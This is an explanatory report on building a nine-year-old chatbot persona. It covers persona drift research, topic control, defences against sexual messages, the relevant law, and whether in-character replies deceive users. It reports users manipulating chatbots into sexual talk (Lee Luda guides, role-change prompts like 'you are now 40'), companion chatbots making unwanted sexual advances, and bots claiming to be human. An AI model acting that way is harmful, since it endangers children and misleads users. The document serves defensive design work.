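Nico's knowledge and vocabulary have to suit his age. It would be odd for him to explain how a central bank works and then say he doesn't know what a president is. Banning long words wouldn't solve this, since many nine-year-olds can say "pachycephalosaurus" but very few use the shorter word "notwithstanding".

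The character also has to make sense over time. Nico can say once that he has swimming tomorrow, but a user who brings up politics three days running will hear the same excuse each day and notice that he never goes. Over several years, a character's age also becomes a problem. Shibuya Mirai was seven in November 2017, and Dentsu's team wanted him to grow up alongside the ward. If he had aged like a real boy, he would now be 16, the team would have had to replace his school, hobbies and childish spelling, and having no view on an election would look like evasion. Keeping him seven for ten years would avoid those problems, but regular users would notice. They accept this from cartoon characters, and would probably accept it from a chatbot that is openly a character. Eugene Goostman's makers, however, wanted users to take him for a real boy, and he was still 13 in 2014, 13 years after they created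 him.

An author can prevent some of these problems by leaving out dates. "I got Biscuit for my birthday" stays true, but "I got Biscuit in 2024" soon implies that Nico has aged.

### Why generated text contradicts a profile

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and asked it about itself. It answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked which city it lived in, and England when asked which country. It gave its age as 16 or 18, depending on the wording of the question.

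They explain that such a model tends to pick the likeliest reply, in effect a "consensus response" of all the people in its training data. The network had no age of its own, and the consensus can change with the wording because different people have answered each version of the question. This is a particular problem for Nico, who is nine, lives with a grandmother, and differs from most people who chat online in almost every other way.

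Li and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each of 74,003 Twitter users a list of numbers, which the network learned from that user's conversations and used whenever it wrote as that person. They tested it with 24 pairs of questions whose answers ought to agree, such as which country and which city the speaker lived in. Leaving out ties, judges found the new network's answers more consistent than the original's in only 56.7 per cent of cases. The answers it wrote as one user had that person living in Jakarta, coming from England and being two different ages.

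In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) described characters in plain sentences, much as operators do in prompts today. An author can write these by hand, unlike a list of numbers learned from tweets. They paid workers to write 1,155 personas, each with at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing one of these characters. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, contains 10,907 conversations.

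Workers then talked to chatbots trained on this data, and to each other, and rated their partner's consistency from 1 to 5. Human partners averaged 4.36. The best chatbot scored 3.44 with a persona and 3.36 without one, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 conversations each. But when workers saw two profiles and guessed which one their partner had used, they were right 81 per cent of the time if the chatbot had a persona and 59 per cent if it didn't. So a profile gave the chatbot recognisable interests but did little to stop it contradicting itself. Workers also found the chatbot less engaging with a persona (3.50) than without one (3.88).

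### Catching contradictions before the user sees them

A program can also produce several possible replies and avoid those that contradict the profile. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset, built from Persona-Chat sentences, for training a checker to detect such contradictions. *Natural language inference* means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Workers labelled each profile sentence with its main fact, such as "I", "have pet", "dog". The researchers then found or created contradictions by changing one part of a fact, so that "i have a brother and 3 sisters" contradicts the same sentence with four sisters. The dataset, Dialogue NLI, has 310,110 training pairs.

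They also counted two statements as contradictory if the same person was unlikely to make both, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sports events. This broad definition suits a child character because it would cover statements such as "I am nine" and "I have a mortgage", which are unlikely to both be true but don't logically contradict each other.

The checker changes the score that the chatbot gives each possible reply:

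new score = s − λ × (s₁ − sₖ) × c

Here s is the reply's original score, s₁ is the best reply's score, and sₖ is the score of the reply in kth place. c is the checker's confidence that the reply contradicts the profile, which is 0 if it finds no contradiction, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. Suppose Nico's program has three possible replies with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the best one mentions a sister. If λ is 1, k is 3 and c is 1 for that reply, the penalty is 0.4. The reply about the sister drops to 0.5, and the program sends the one that scored 0.8.

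Welleck and colleagues tested the checker on sets of possible replies that each included ten contradictory ones. For statements about what the speaker had, such as a pet or a sibling, the chatbot's top choice was a contradiction 32.5 per cent of the time without the checker and 9.0 per cent with it. In live conversations, people marked 25 per cent of replies as contradictory without the checker and 16 per cent with it, although both figures are rough estimates.

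The checker compares only two sentences at a time. If Nico says that he's nine, that Gran gave him Biscuit when he started school, and that he has had Biscuit for two years, any two of these statements fit together. But all three can be true only if he started school at seven.

A chatbot can also contradict something it said earlier that isn't in its profile. For *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) had people write 17,713 conversations that end with a speaker contradicting their own earlier words. They used this dataset, DECODE, to train a detector that compares a speaker's latest line with each of their previous ones. The best version was right 84.7 per cent of the time on conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended in a contradiction.

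Real contradictions are rarer than that, which makes the detector much less useful for blocking replies. In the complete logs of the same conversations, it found 74 per cent of the 381 contradictions, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct. It caught roughly 280 contradictions and raised 900 false alarms, so an operator who blocked every reply it flagged would mostly be blocking good ones.

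False alarms do less harm when the program has another reply ready. Nie and colleagues used the detector to choose among 40 possible replies from BlenderBot, at points in conversations where half of the original replies had been contradictions. People judged 25.6 per cent of the chosen replies contradictory, compared with 31.8 per cent without the detector. The detector flagged only 1.1 per cent of them, which is a good reason not to use a filter's own judgments to evaluate it. Another method of generating replies often produced near copies, so if one contained a contradiction, the others usually did too.

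*MoCoRP* (2025) describes later research that built on both datasets. An operator can now give a language model the whole profile and the conversation, and ask it to check each reply. This should catch problems like those with Nico's school and tortoise, but it makes the user wait longer.

### Persona drift

A current model with Nico's age in its instructions is unlikely to state it incorrectly in the first few replies. Errors tend to come later, through *persona drift*, the gradual loss of the assigned character over a long conversation.

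In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven language models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The user asked about the character's life and tastes in some conversations and for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others. Another model rated how well each reply matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether it stayed in character.

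All three ratings fell during the conversations, and they fell more when the user wanted practical help. The models went back to sounding like ordinary assistants, rather than behaving randomly or turning into other people. By the last round, 41 per cent fewer word patterns distinguished the characters' replies from those of the same models with no character. The conversations fitted comfortably within the amount of text each model could read at once, so the models could still read the description of the character.

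*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a common explanation for drift, which is that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. If Nico's instructions are 200 words long and each exchange adds 60, the instructions are about 3 per cent of the text after 100 exchanges. The model can also imitate its earlier replies, so one grown-up answer probably makes the next more likely.

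How soon this happens is less clear. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites an earlier finding of significant drift within eight rounds, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that this came from LLaMA-2-70B, an old model, talking to itself. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, larger models drifted less, though even the largest drifted. Newer models may stay in character for longer still. The test conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of the real conversations in a large collection, so most of Nico's users would leave well before round 100.

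An operator can measure drift by asking the character the same questions before a conversation and at points during it. *SPASM* (2026) embeds the first and later answers and defines drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If Nico's first and later descriptions of himself have a similarity of 0.7, his drift is 0.3. This measure should detect changes in manner better than wrong facts, because "I'm nine" and "I'm eleven" are likely to have similar embeddings.

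### Drift inside the model

Models can drift even when nobody has given them a character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, had three models play 275 roles. They recorded the models' *activations*, the numbers a neural network calculates internally as it produces text. In these activations, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant, with consultants and reviewers among the most similar and ghosts and bards among the least.

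The researchers then gave the models no role and let them talk to simulated users. The models stayed close to the default assistant when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users described painful feelings or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to their usual persona.

A model's position on this scale depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. So drift may accumulate less steadily than the round-by-round averages suggest. If the same is true of assigned characters, a question about Biscuit could get the model to play Nico again after an hour of talking about recipes. That would fit Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that characters last longer when users ask about them.

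Lu and colleagues used *activation capping* to keep a model in its assistant character. At each step, the program measures how assistant-like the activations are and raises any value below a set minimum to that minimum. Capping cut harmful replies to prompts designed to exploit role-play by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

It would probably be the wrong tool for Nico, because it pulls the model towards the assistant, which he isn't supposed to be. An operator would need the pattern of activations that goes with talking like a child. Persona vectors, another method from Anthropic researchers, might provide it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Developers can use it to monitor, strengthen or suppress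 the trait without retraining the model.

A vector for childishness could keep Nico's manner steady, but it wouldn't contain the fact that he has no sister. The operator would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out their models usually don't give.

### What a prompt guarantees

The model can read the description of Nico's character in its prompt only if the program sends it with every message and doesn't cut it off when the conversation gets too long. Even then, the model may overlook a fact, invent new ones, show knowledge a nine-year-old wouldn't have, or sound like an adult by message 80.

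A stored answer guarantees the exact words when the program picks it. If a language model writes the other replies, its input must include the stored lines the program has already sent, so that new replies can be consistent with them. In a long conversation, the program can repeat a short description of Nico in that input, just before the user's latest message.

The author also has to decide what happens to facts the model invents. If the model tells one user that Biscuit is 40 years old, that fact exists only in that conversation, and the next user may hear that he is 12. The program could save the age for the first user, or the author could review invented facts and add the good ones to the store for everyone. Saving them automatically is risky, because a user who persuaded Nico to describe a political rally could make the rally a permanent part of his childhood.

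### What users notice

In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the subjects of 22,374 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service where people create characters and chat with them. About 23 per cent of the posts were about whether a character could follow the conversation, which included remembering who it was.

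Users described basic failures. One character, whose creator had given only his surname, asked who the user meant when she called him by his first name. Another was supposed to be 5 feet 3 inches tall but "towered over" a user who was 5 feet 5. Ma and colleagues think a stock phrase from romantic fiction overrode the user's instructions. This closely resembles the consensus response that Li and colleagues described ten years earlier, although the newer model writes far better.

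Many users work hard to keep their characters consistent. One wrote a summary every four messages to remind a character of the plot, and others edited or deleted replies that didn't fit. But another user closed the chat at once when a character claimed to be someone else from the same story. Nico's users would probably be more like that user, since people trying a public chatbot usually can't edit its replies and have less reason to work at keeping it consistent.

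The 23 per cent figure doesn't measure how often characters fail, because people are more likely to post when something goes wrong. The forum's members are also keen role-players, who mind more than a casual user would if Nico forgets his grandmother's name on message 90.

A toy's answers also have to match its body and voice. Raicu's December 2025 blog post, *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, refers to two such lapses in its title. A child can see that a toy sunflower isn't a cactus, but the language model inside can't, so the maker has to tell the model what the toy looks like.

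Raicu also describes an NBC News test in which a plush toy, when asked whether Taiwan was a country, repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China". NBC found that the toy sometimes indicated that it was programmed to reflect the values of the Chinese Communist Party, so the answer may have come from an instruction rather than drift. Either way, the word "inalienable" was out of character for a soft toy, and the change of voice made the answer even more noticeable.

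### How large the back-story should be

A small store is easy to keep consistent, but it leaves more questions to the language model or the fallback. Pereira and colleagues report that the developers of Edgar, a palace butler character with poor hearing, used lines from film subtitles to answer questions outside his subject. He could then answer 72 per cent of them, and about 65 per cent of those answers were appropriate, so he gave a suitable reply to just under half. Lines taken from different film characters can contradict each other, and Pereira and colleagues list avoiding contradictory answers as an unsolved problem.

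A larger store covers more questions, but the work of checking it grows faster than the store, because n facts make n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that could contradict each other. Fifty facts make 1,225 pairs, and 1,000 facts, about as many answers as Gunrock had, make 499,500. Most pairs are of unrelated facts, so an author can sort the facts by subject and check within each group. Twenty groups of 50 make 24,500 pairs, which software can check easily. But if the software raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of them, somebody has to read 245 harmless pairs to find the real mistakes. Checking within groups will also miss contradictions between them, such as one involving the sister in the answers about food.

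More facts also give users more to ask about. If Nico has a brother, users will ask his name, his age and whether they fight, and each answer is a new fact that another answer could contradict. Some facts lead to difficult subjects, as when a father in the army prompts questions about wars. Even Nico's grandmother is a risky choice, because users will ask where his parents are. If the author hasn't written an answer, the language model may generate one, such as that they died.

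The author should probably start with the questions people ask most, such as where Nico lives and whether he has a pet, and add others as they come up in real conversations. The author should also write down what Nico doesn't have. For example, a short line like "No brothers or sisters" keeps the chatbot from inventing siblings.

### When a lapse in character is a lapse in topic control

An operator might rely on the character to avoid politics, by telling the language model that Nico is nine and doesn't know about elections. Then the model avoids politics only while it stays in character. If it drifts back into acting as an ordinary assistant, it may give a proper answer to the next question about tax policy. The answer will probably be balanced, since leading companies now train their assistants to be balanced, but the operator had decided not to discuss tax policy at all.

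Users can cause the same failure on purpose by telling Nico that he is now 40, or by asking him for help with one practical task after another until he stops sounding like a child.

A perfectly consistent Nico may still talk politics. If a user asks what his gran thinks of the president, "She says he's a crook" is something a nine-year-old might say. Staying in character doesn't guarantee safety in other ways either. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, models playing characters complied with harmful requests more often at the start of conversations than the same models without a character, and this difference shrank as the models drifted out of character. None of the characters was a young child, so Nico might behave differently.

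A separate sensitive-topic classifier doesn't drift, because it has no character to maintain, but the character's consistency still matters for the messages the classifier misses. Xu and colleagues' classifier missed about 11 per cent of political messages, so about 110 of every 1,000 political questions would reach the language model. If Nico stays in character and avoids the subject in 90 per cent of those cases, 11 users get a political answer. If he has drifted and avoids it only half the time, 55 do. An operator who tests Nico with political questions only at the start of a conversation will see the lower number, so some test questions should come after an hour of chat about recipes and homework.

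## Sexual messages to a child character

Failing to refuse a sexual message is far worse when the chatbot's character is a child. If Nico joins in, the operator's program has produced sexual talk with a depicted child, whereas an adult character that joins in has broken the operator's rules. Sex still looks like the easiest subject for a child character to avoid, because Nico has an obvious reason not to understand a sexual message and a refusal would be in character.

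Suppose an operator thinks one sexual reply from a child character is as bad as 20 from an adult one. Then using a child character reduces the harm from sexual replies only if it cuts their number by more than 95 per cent. It could do this by discouraging users from sending sexual messages, or by making the program refuse them more reliably.

Even a refusal can fail if Nico delivers it. When a user asks about an election, "I don't know about that stuff" works because it gives them nothing to argue with. After a sexual message, the same reply keeps a puzzled child in the conversation, and the user can continue the scene.

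The objection applies mainly to characters that use a language model. A program that only sends stored lines can't write anything sexual, though it might reply to a sexual question with a "yes" that was written for an innocent one.

### How often users do this

Antonella De Angeli found that ten per cent of the words people typed to one chatbot were offensive, Times Higher Education reported. She doubted that people were simply having fun. Some seemed to want to put the machine in its place, though others treated it with compassion, like a new friend. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) concluded in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* that people may treat a talking computer as something "not quite an object yet not quite human".

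The 10 per cent figure is old, covers insults as well as sexual language, and is a share of words, not users. If 99 users type 100 polite words each and one user types 1,100 offensive ones, the share is 10 per cent. An operator needs to know how many users send sexual messages as well as how many messages they send, because blocking one persistent user is much easier than dealing with a habit many users share.

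In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Lee (2021), in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, reports that the developers based its language on messages between couples. A news report in the AI Incident Database says that the chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days, and that some men manipulated it into sexual conversations. Users of male-dominated forums posted guides to doing this.

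Scatter Lab then suspended the service, mainly because of Luda's offensive remarks about sexual minorities and disabled people. The company's chief executive defended the chatbot, and The Korea Herald reported his hope for it in *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021).

Luda was an adult, so her case doesn't show how users treat a child character. But the guides would be a problem for any character. Nico might refuse 999 out of 1,000 sexual messages in an operator's test, but a user could then post the wording that got past him for others to copy. If one in 1,000 of Luda's users had followed a guide, that would have been 750 people.

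### Whether a young age puts people off

Adults may hold back some subjects in front of a child, but users of a chatbot with a nine-year-old persona usually know that there is no child. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a user of *Chorus*, a chat service whose replies came from paid workers. The user sent sexual content, hate speech and threats for nearly three sessions, apparently believing that Chorus was software. On realising that people were replying, the user apologised, and the rest of the conversation was normal. This is only one person, but it fits the idea that people restrain themselves when they think someone is there.

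There is much stronger evidence that a young age attracts some people. In 2013 the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes created Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old Filipino girl. The Independent's *Activists use CGI 10-year-old Filipino girl 'Sweetie' to snare thousands of paedophiles* describes researchers logging in to public chat rooms as Sweetie and making her age clear. About 20,000 people approached her over ten weeks, WSHU (2013) reports, and the charity identified 999 men and one woman from 71 countries. Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016) refers to 15 chatbots, which conflicts with The Independent's account that people operated her.

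Sweetie's operators were looking for offenders, so they went where offenders were likely to be, and they couldn't count the people who saw her age and stayed away. The men who contacted her also thought she was a real girl. People who want to reach a real child may have no interest in Nico. Others may message him because they think it harms nobody, even though they would never approach a real child. The Sweetie case shows that a stated age of ten doesn't deter everyone, but operators can't use it to predict whether Nico would get more sexual messages than an adult character.

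A randomised experiment could test whether a character's stated age affects how users send it sexual messages. The operator would run one chatbot with the same name and opening line for everyone, and tell each new user at random that the character is nine, that he is 30, or nothing about his age. Every sexual message would get the same fixed refusal, so the experiment needn't produce any sexual replies. The operator would compare how many users in each group sent at least one sexual message, how many they sent, and how often they tried again after the refusal. A young age might put off most people who are joking but attract a few who are very persistent, and an average would hide this.

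The experiment would need a lot of users, because most people presumably don't send such messages. Suppose 2 per cent of users send one to the adult character and 1.5 per cent send one to the child. The operator would need about 10,800 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Luda gained roughly 37,500 users a day, so the operator of an equally popular chatbot could finish the experiment in a day or two.

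### When the chatbot makes the advance

An operator can't prevent the problem just by screening what users type, because a language model may bring up sex unprompted. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines app reviews that complain about Replika, a companion chatbot. In 177 of these reviews (22.1 per cent), users described sexual behaviour that continued even though they objected or showed no interest. In 11.6 per cent, users complained that Replika began a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue it.

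Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes the first figure as 22 per cent of users, but it is a share of about 800 reviews that mentioned harassment or other unwanted behaviour. The reviews can't show what share of all Replika users had this experience. The earliest dated from 2017, so the problem wasn't a brief fault.

Replika's character is an adult companion, so its makers may have tolerated some flirting. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of Character.AI's official Discord forum, found complaints that a stated age didn't stop the flirting. Half of the 4,172 people who introduced themselves on the forum gave an age between 13 and 17.

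The researchers also analysed 148 posts by users under 18. In several, users complained that adult characters had made sexual or romantic advances to the underage characters they were playing. One user had created a 16-year-old who went to a foster father for comfort, and the foster father repeatedly made advances. Others wanted stories about brothers and sisters, but the chatbot kept turning them into romances.

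We can't tell from these posts how often this happens, partly because many came from channels for feedback and feature requests, where people go to complain. The user also played the child and the model played the adult, the reverse of Nico's case. A model may give more weight to an age in its own description than to one in the user's. But Blake and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards romance and doesn't keep to the descriptions it is given, and both faults could affect a child character too. Given these complaints, an operator shouldn't expect the words "You are nine" to restrain a model by themselves.

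Character.AI's filters didn't prevent these advances, yet users complained that the filters blocked harmless fantasy violence, such as a dragon attacking a village. A filter that looks for violent words will block the dragon scene, but recognising an improper advance may require knowing who the characters are and how old.

Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters starting 25 November 2025. This may protect young users, but it does not stop an adult from sending sexual messages to a child character.

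### The law in late 2026

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* comes closest to describing the problem. It prohibits anyone from intentionally developing or distributing an AI system that has text conversations describing or simulating sexual conduct while "impersonating or imitating a child younger than 18". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state's published code.

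Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and only after giving the operator 60 days to fix the problem. A court can then impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the operator could have fixed, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. If the violation continues, the penalty is $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

The word "intentionally" is open to argument, because Nico's operator intends to release him but doesn't intend him to talk about sex, and the law doesn't specify which intention counts. The law also protects operators in some cases where another person misuses the system, or where operators discover the violation through their own testing. An operator who has tested Nico thoroughly and kept records is therefore in a better position than one who simply relied on the persona.

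The UK has stricter rules for images than for text. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers photographs, images that look like photographs and certain other prohibited images, but not written conversation. In August 2026, the official text of the Act still listed the offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

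Written conversation can still be illegal in England and Wales under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Obscene Publications*, an obscene article can be something to read, and sending it to one other person counts as publishing it. In a 2012 case, the court held that the Act covered an explicit internet conversation about fantasies of abusing children. The prosecution must show that the material would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, and the maximum sentence is five years.

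The guidance doesn't mention chatbots, so it is unclear whether a court would treat Nico's operator as the publisher of a reply written by a model. The Act provides a defence for people who had not examined the material and had no reasonable cause to suspect it was obscene. The operator would probably find that defence hard to use if its records already contained complaints about similar replies.

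The Online Safety Act 2023, which places duties on online services, lists publishing obscene material as a child sexual abuse offence only if the material encourages people to commit certain offences against children. Most of the other offences on the list involve images or real children.

The Act also doesn't yet apply to every chatbot. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act covers chatbots that are part of a service where users share content, that search more than one website or database, or that publish pornographic images, video or audio. It would probably cover Nico if he were part of a social media app, but probably not if he were a text-only chatbot on his own website with no web search.

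On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to close this gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) notes that Ofcom, the regulator, could investigate the social network X over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok, but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ministers are consulting only on how to extend the law, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation ends on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Ofcom could then fine services up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, if they fail to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content.

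Other laws also focus on images. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse defines the banned material mainly by its visual content. The US federal law on child pornography does the same, though federal obscenity law can apply to text. Leiden's legal experts concluded that whether the men who approached Sweetie had broken the law depended on the country. An operator whose chatbot is available worldwide would be wise to follow the strictest rule that might apply, which for text means never letting the child character take part in sexual exchanges.

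### Refusing without the character

The safest way to do this is to take the decision away from Nico. His operator could handle each message as follows:

1. A classifier reads the message and the last few exchanges. It has no persona and doesn't use the model that plays Nico.
2. If the user seems to be reporting abuse or asking for help, the program drops the character and gives plain advice.
3. If the message is a sexual approach, the program sends a fixed notice and closes the conversation.
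4. Otherwise the program finds or writes a reply. A second classifier reads the reply together with the user's message before the program sends it.

The order of the second and third steps matters because a child who tells Nico that an adult has touched them may use the same words as someone sending a sexual message. Closing the conversation would punish the child for telling someone.

The last step has to cover stored answers as well as generated ones, because an innocent "Yes, I like that" could be terrible in reply to a sexual message that the first classifier missed.

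A general classifier for sensitive topics may not be good enough for the first step. The one Xu and colleagues built missed about two-thirds of the test messages about sex and dating. Nico's operator should also set a low cut-off for this subject, because missing a sexual message is worse than stopping an innocent one.

Two checks are much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose users send 1,000 sexual messages and Nico's model, relying on the persona alone, responds sexually to 100 of them. If the first classifier catches 90 per cent of the messages, about ten sexual replies remain, and if the second catches 90 per cent of those, about one remains. But if the operator trained both classifiers on the same examples, the second may miss the same messages as the first, and the number could stay close to ten.

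The notice should be plain: "This is an automated character. It doesn't take part in sexual conversations, and this chat is closed." It shouldn't use Nico's voice or mention swimming. It also shouldn't insult the user, as Zo did, since the classifier will sometimes be wrong. Nor should it suggest another topic, as BlenderBot did, because that would keep the child character in the conversation and give the user another try.

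Closing the conversation also stops the sexual message from influencing what the model writes next, as long as a new chat starts without the old text. Users shouldn't be able to edit Nico's replies, because they could write a sexual reply themselves and ask the model to continue. If someone keeps starting new chats to try different wordings, the operator can suspend the account.

Nico also shouldn't be able to produce pictures of himself. Drexel reports that 13 per cent of the Replika complaints involved unwanted requests to exchange photos. A sexual picture of a child character could also break laws that don't apply to text. An operator who lets users send pictures to the character, as Shibuya Mirai's makers did, has to screen those pictures too.

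The operator can still tell the model that Nico is nine and never discusses sex. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and may prevent some bad replies, but testers should find out what happens when it fails. They can switch off the classifiers in a private copy of the chatbot and send Nico sexual messages, including some late in a long conversation, to see how much the chatbot relies on them.

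Strict checks will also interrupt some innocent conversations. If a user asks whether Nico has a girlfriend, the classifier may not be able to distinguish a friendly question from the start of a sexual conversation. The program could answer borderline messages with a plain notice that the character doesn't discuss relationships, and close the chat only if the user persists. A few people will find this heavy-handed, but they lose only a casual chat with a fictional character.

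## Whether the character deceives the user

When a user sends Nico a sexual message, the operator can drop the character and reply with a plain notice. When a user asks about an election, the program stays in character and says Nico doesn't know about that stuff, even if the underlying language model could explain the voting system in detail. Whether this reply deceives the user depends on what the user already believes and what the operator wants them to believe.

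### Lying, deceiving and pretending

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. Deceiving someone means deliberately giving them a false belief, so a lie that nobody believes doesn't deceive anyone. Deception also doesn't require a false statement, or even words. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) repeats an example from earlier research, in which a robot appears to cover its eyes but keeps watching through a camera in its neck.

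In open pretence, a person says false things without asking anyone to believe them. When an actor playing Hamlet says that his uncle is a murderer, the audience knows he isn't accusing a real person. The philosopher John Searle argued that novelists do something similar, because they only pretend to make statements. Machines have also been used for open pretence. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) describes Elektro, a robot that Westinghouse showed at the 1939 World's Fair. Elektro would say that he wanted a cigarette, and an attendant would put one in his mouth and light it. The audience presumably enjoyed the trick without believing that the robot wanted to smoke.

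A pretence is open only if the audience knows it is one. An actor who rehearses a murder confession on a crowded train may frighten the other passengers with words that would alarm nobody in a theatre.

Users can be wrong about what Nico is and about why he won't answer. A notice that he is a chatbot corrects only the first mistake.

### Who would be deceiving them

These definitions all depend on what the speaker intends. A program that looks up a stored line doesn't intend anything, so if anyone is deceiving the user, it is a person. That person needn't be the writer who gave Nico his tortoise, since the writer was writing fiction. But an operator who puts Nico on a homework forum with a boy's photograph and no notice that he is a chatbot is using that fiction to deceive people, just as a newspaper would be if it printed a short story as news.

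Eugene Goostman's makers wanted contest judges to take it for a real boy, but the judges knew that some of their conversation partners were machines, and they had agreed to be tested.

A language model complicates the question of deception because it may claim to be a real boy when nobody wrote or wanted that line. People disagree about whether a model can lie, because they disagree about whether it can have beliefs and intentions, but the operator doesn't have to settle that question. The first such claim misleads the user even if it is an accident. If the operator sees it in the logs and changes nothing, later claims of this kind are no longer accidental.

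EU law avoids the problem of intention by making one party responsible. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI falls on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A company that modifies another provider's system and offers the result under its own name also becomes a provider. An operator who builds Nico on a rented language model would therefore probably have to tell Nico's users that he is an AI.

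### Four lines from a child character

Suppose Nico is seven instead of nine and has a mother. Each of the following lines can mean something different to a user who knows he is a program than to one who doesn't.

"I'm seven" is harmless to a user who knows that a chatbot is playing a character, because they take it as a fact about the character, like Hamlet's being a prince. Shibuya Mirai's makers introduced him as an AI, so his age shouldn't have deceived anyone who saw the introduction. A user who thinks Nico is a real child will believe the line and act on it, for example by worrying that he is online at midnight.

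The reply "I don't know what that is" is harder to judge. Suppose a user asks Nico what abortion is. This reply would have been more or less true from Eugene, whose ignorance was mostly real, but from a language model the ignorance is feigned. Even a user who knows there is no boy may conclude that the program is too simple to answer, or that it misunderstood, and try again in other words. In fact the operator has blocked the subject, and rewording the question is not supposed to work.

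A chatbot that says "My mum says I can't talk about that" tells the user that the subject is off limits, so the user can stop trying. Some users will take "mum" to mean the company and enjoy the joke. But the line also gives a false reason. A mother who forbids a subject is usually protecting her child, whereas the operator may be protecting its reputation or obeying a government. If Xiaoice had used this excuse to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square, it would have presented censorship as a mother's concern for her child.

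This line could also harm a user who is a child. A girl trying to tell Nico that someone hits her would learn that mothers don't want children to talk about being hit.

The reply "No, I'm a real boy" is a lie if the operator wrote it or chose to allow it and the user sincerely wants to know, because a sincere question is not part of the story. The reply might not fool someone who already suspects the truth, but some philosophers think a person can lie without expecting to be believed. Their usual example is a student who denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated, because the dean punishes only students who confess.

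The exception is a user who asks as part of a game. A child who has cast Nico as Pinocchio may want him to say that he is a real boy. If the program can't tell whether a question is sincere, it should answer plainly and offer to go on with the story, because interrupting a game does much less harm than deceiving someone who wanted the truth.

### The argument from open fiction

An operator could defend everything Nico says as follows:

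1. The operator tells users that Nico is a chatbot.
2. Users who know this treat him as a fictional character.
3. Open fiction doesn't deceive anyone.
4. So nothing that Nico says in character deceives anyone.

This is a good defence of much of what the character says. An adult who has just read the notice doesn't form a false belief about a tortoise on hearing that Biscuit eats lettuce. But the premises don't hold for all users and all lines, as the operator needs them to.

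The European Commission says that a statement in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs" isn't enough by itself to tell users they're talking to an AI. It also warns of "banner blindness", people's tendency to overlook notices they see all the time.

Even a good notice informs only the people who read it. A father might read it, then hand the phone to his daughter, who hasn't. A regular user might read it in January and by June have heard a great deal about Nico's grandmother without another reminder that Nico is software. In a shop, someone may join a conversation with the chatbot halfway through and miss the notice.

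Even experts can be fooled if they aren't told they are talking to a chatbot. Pereira and colleagues mention the psychologist Robert Epstein, who believed for several months that a chatbot he had met through online dating was a "slim, attractive brunette". Nico's operator would presumably do better than a dating bot's, but the case shows how long a false belief can last when nothing corrects it.

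### Asking whether it is a person

Users who missed the notice can still ask whether they are talking to a chatbot. Gros and colleagues (2021) studied whether chatbots recognise this question and how they reply.

People have many ways of asking whether they are talking to a chatbot, including "Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot?" The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building questions from interchangeable parts. In their simplest example, two openings ("are you a" and "am I talking to a") and six nouns make 12 questions. The full grammar, which they extended with suggestions from 34 people, can produce more than 100,000. They also collected messages that resemble the question but don't ask it, such as "Do you like robots?"

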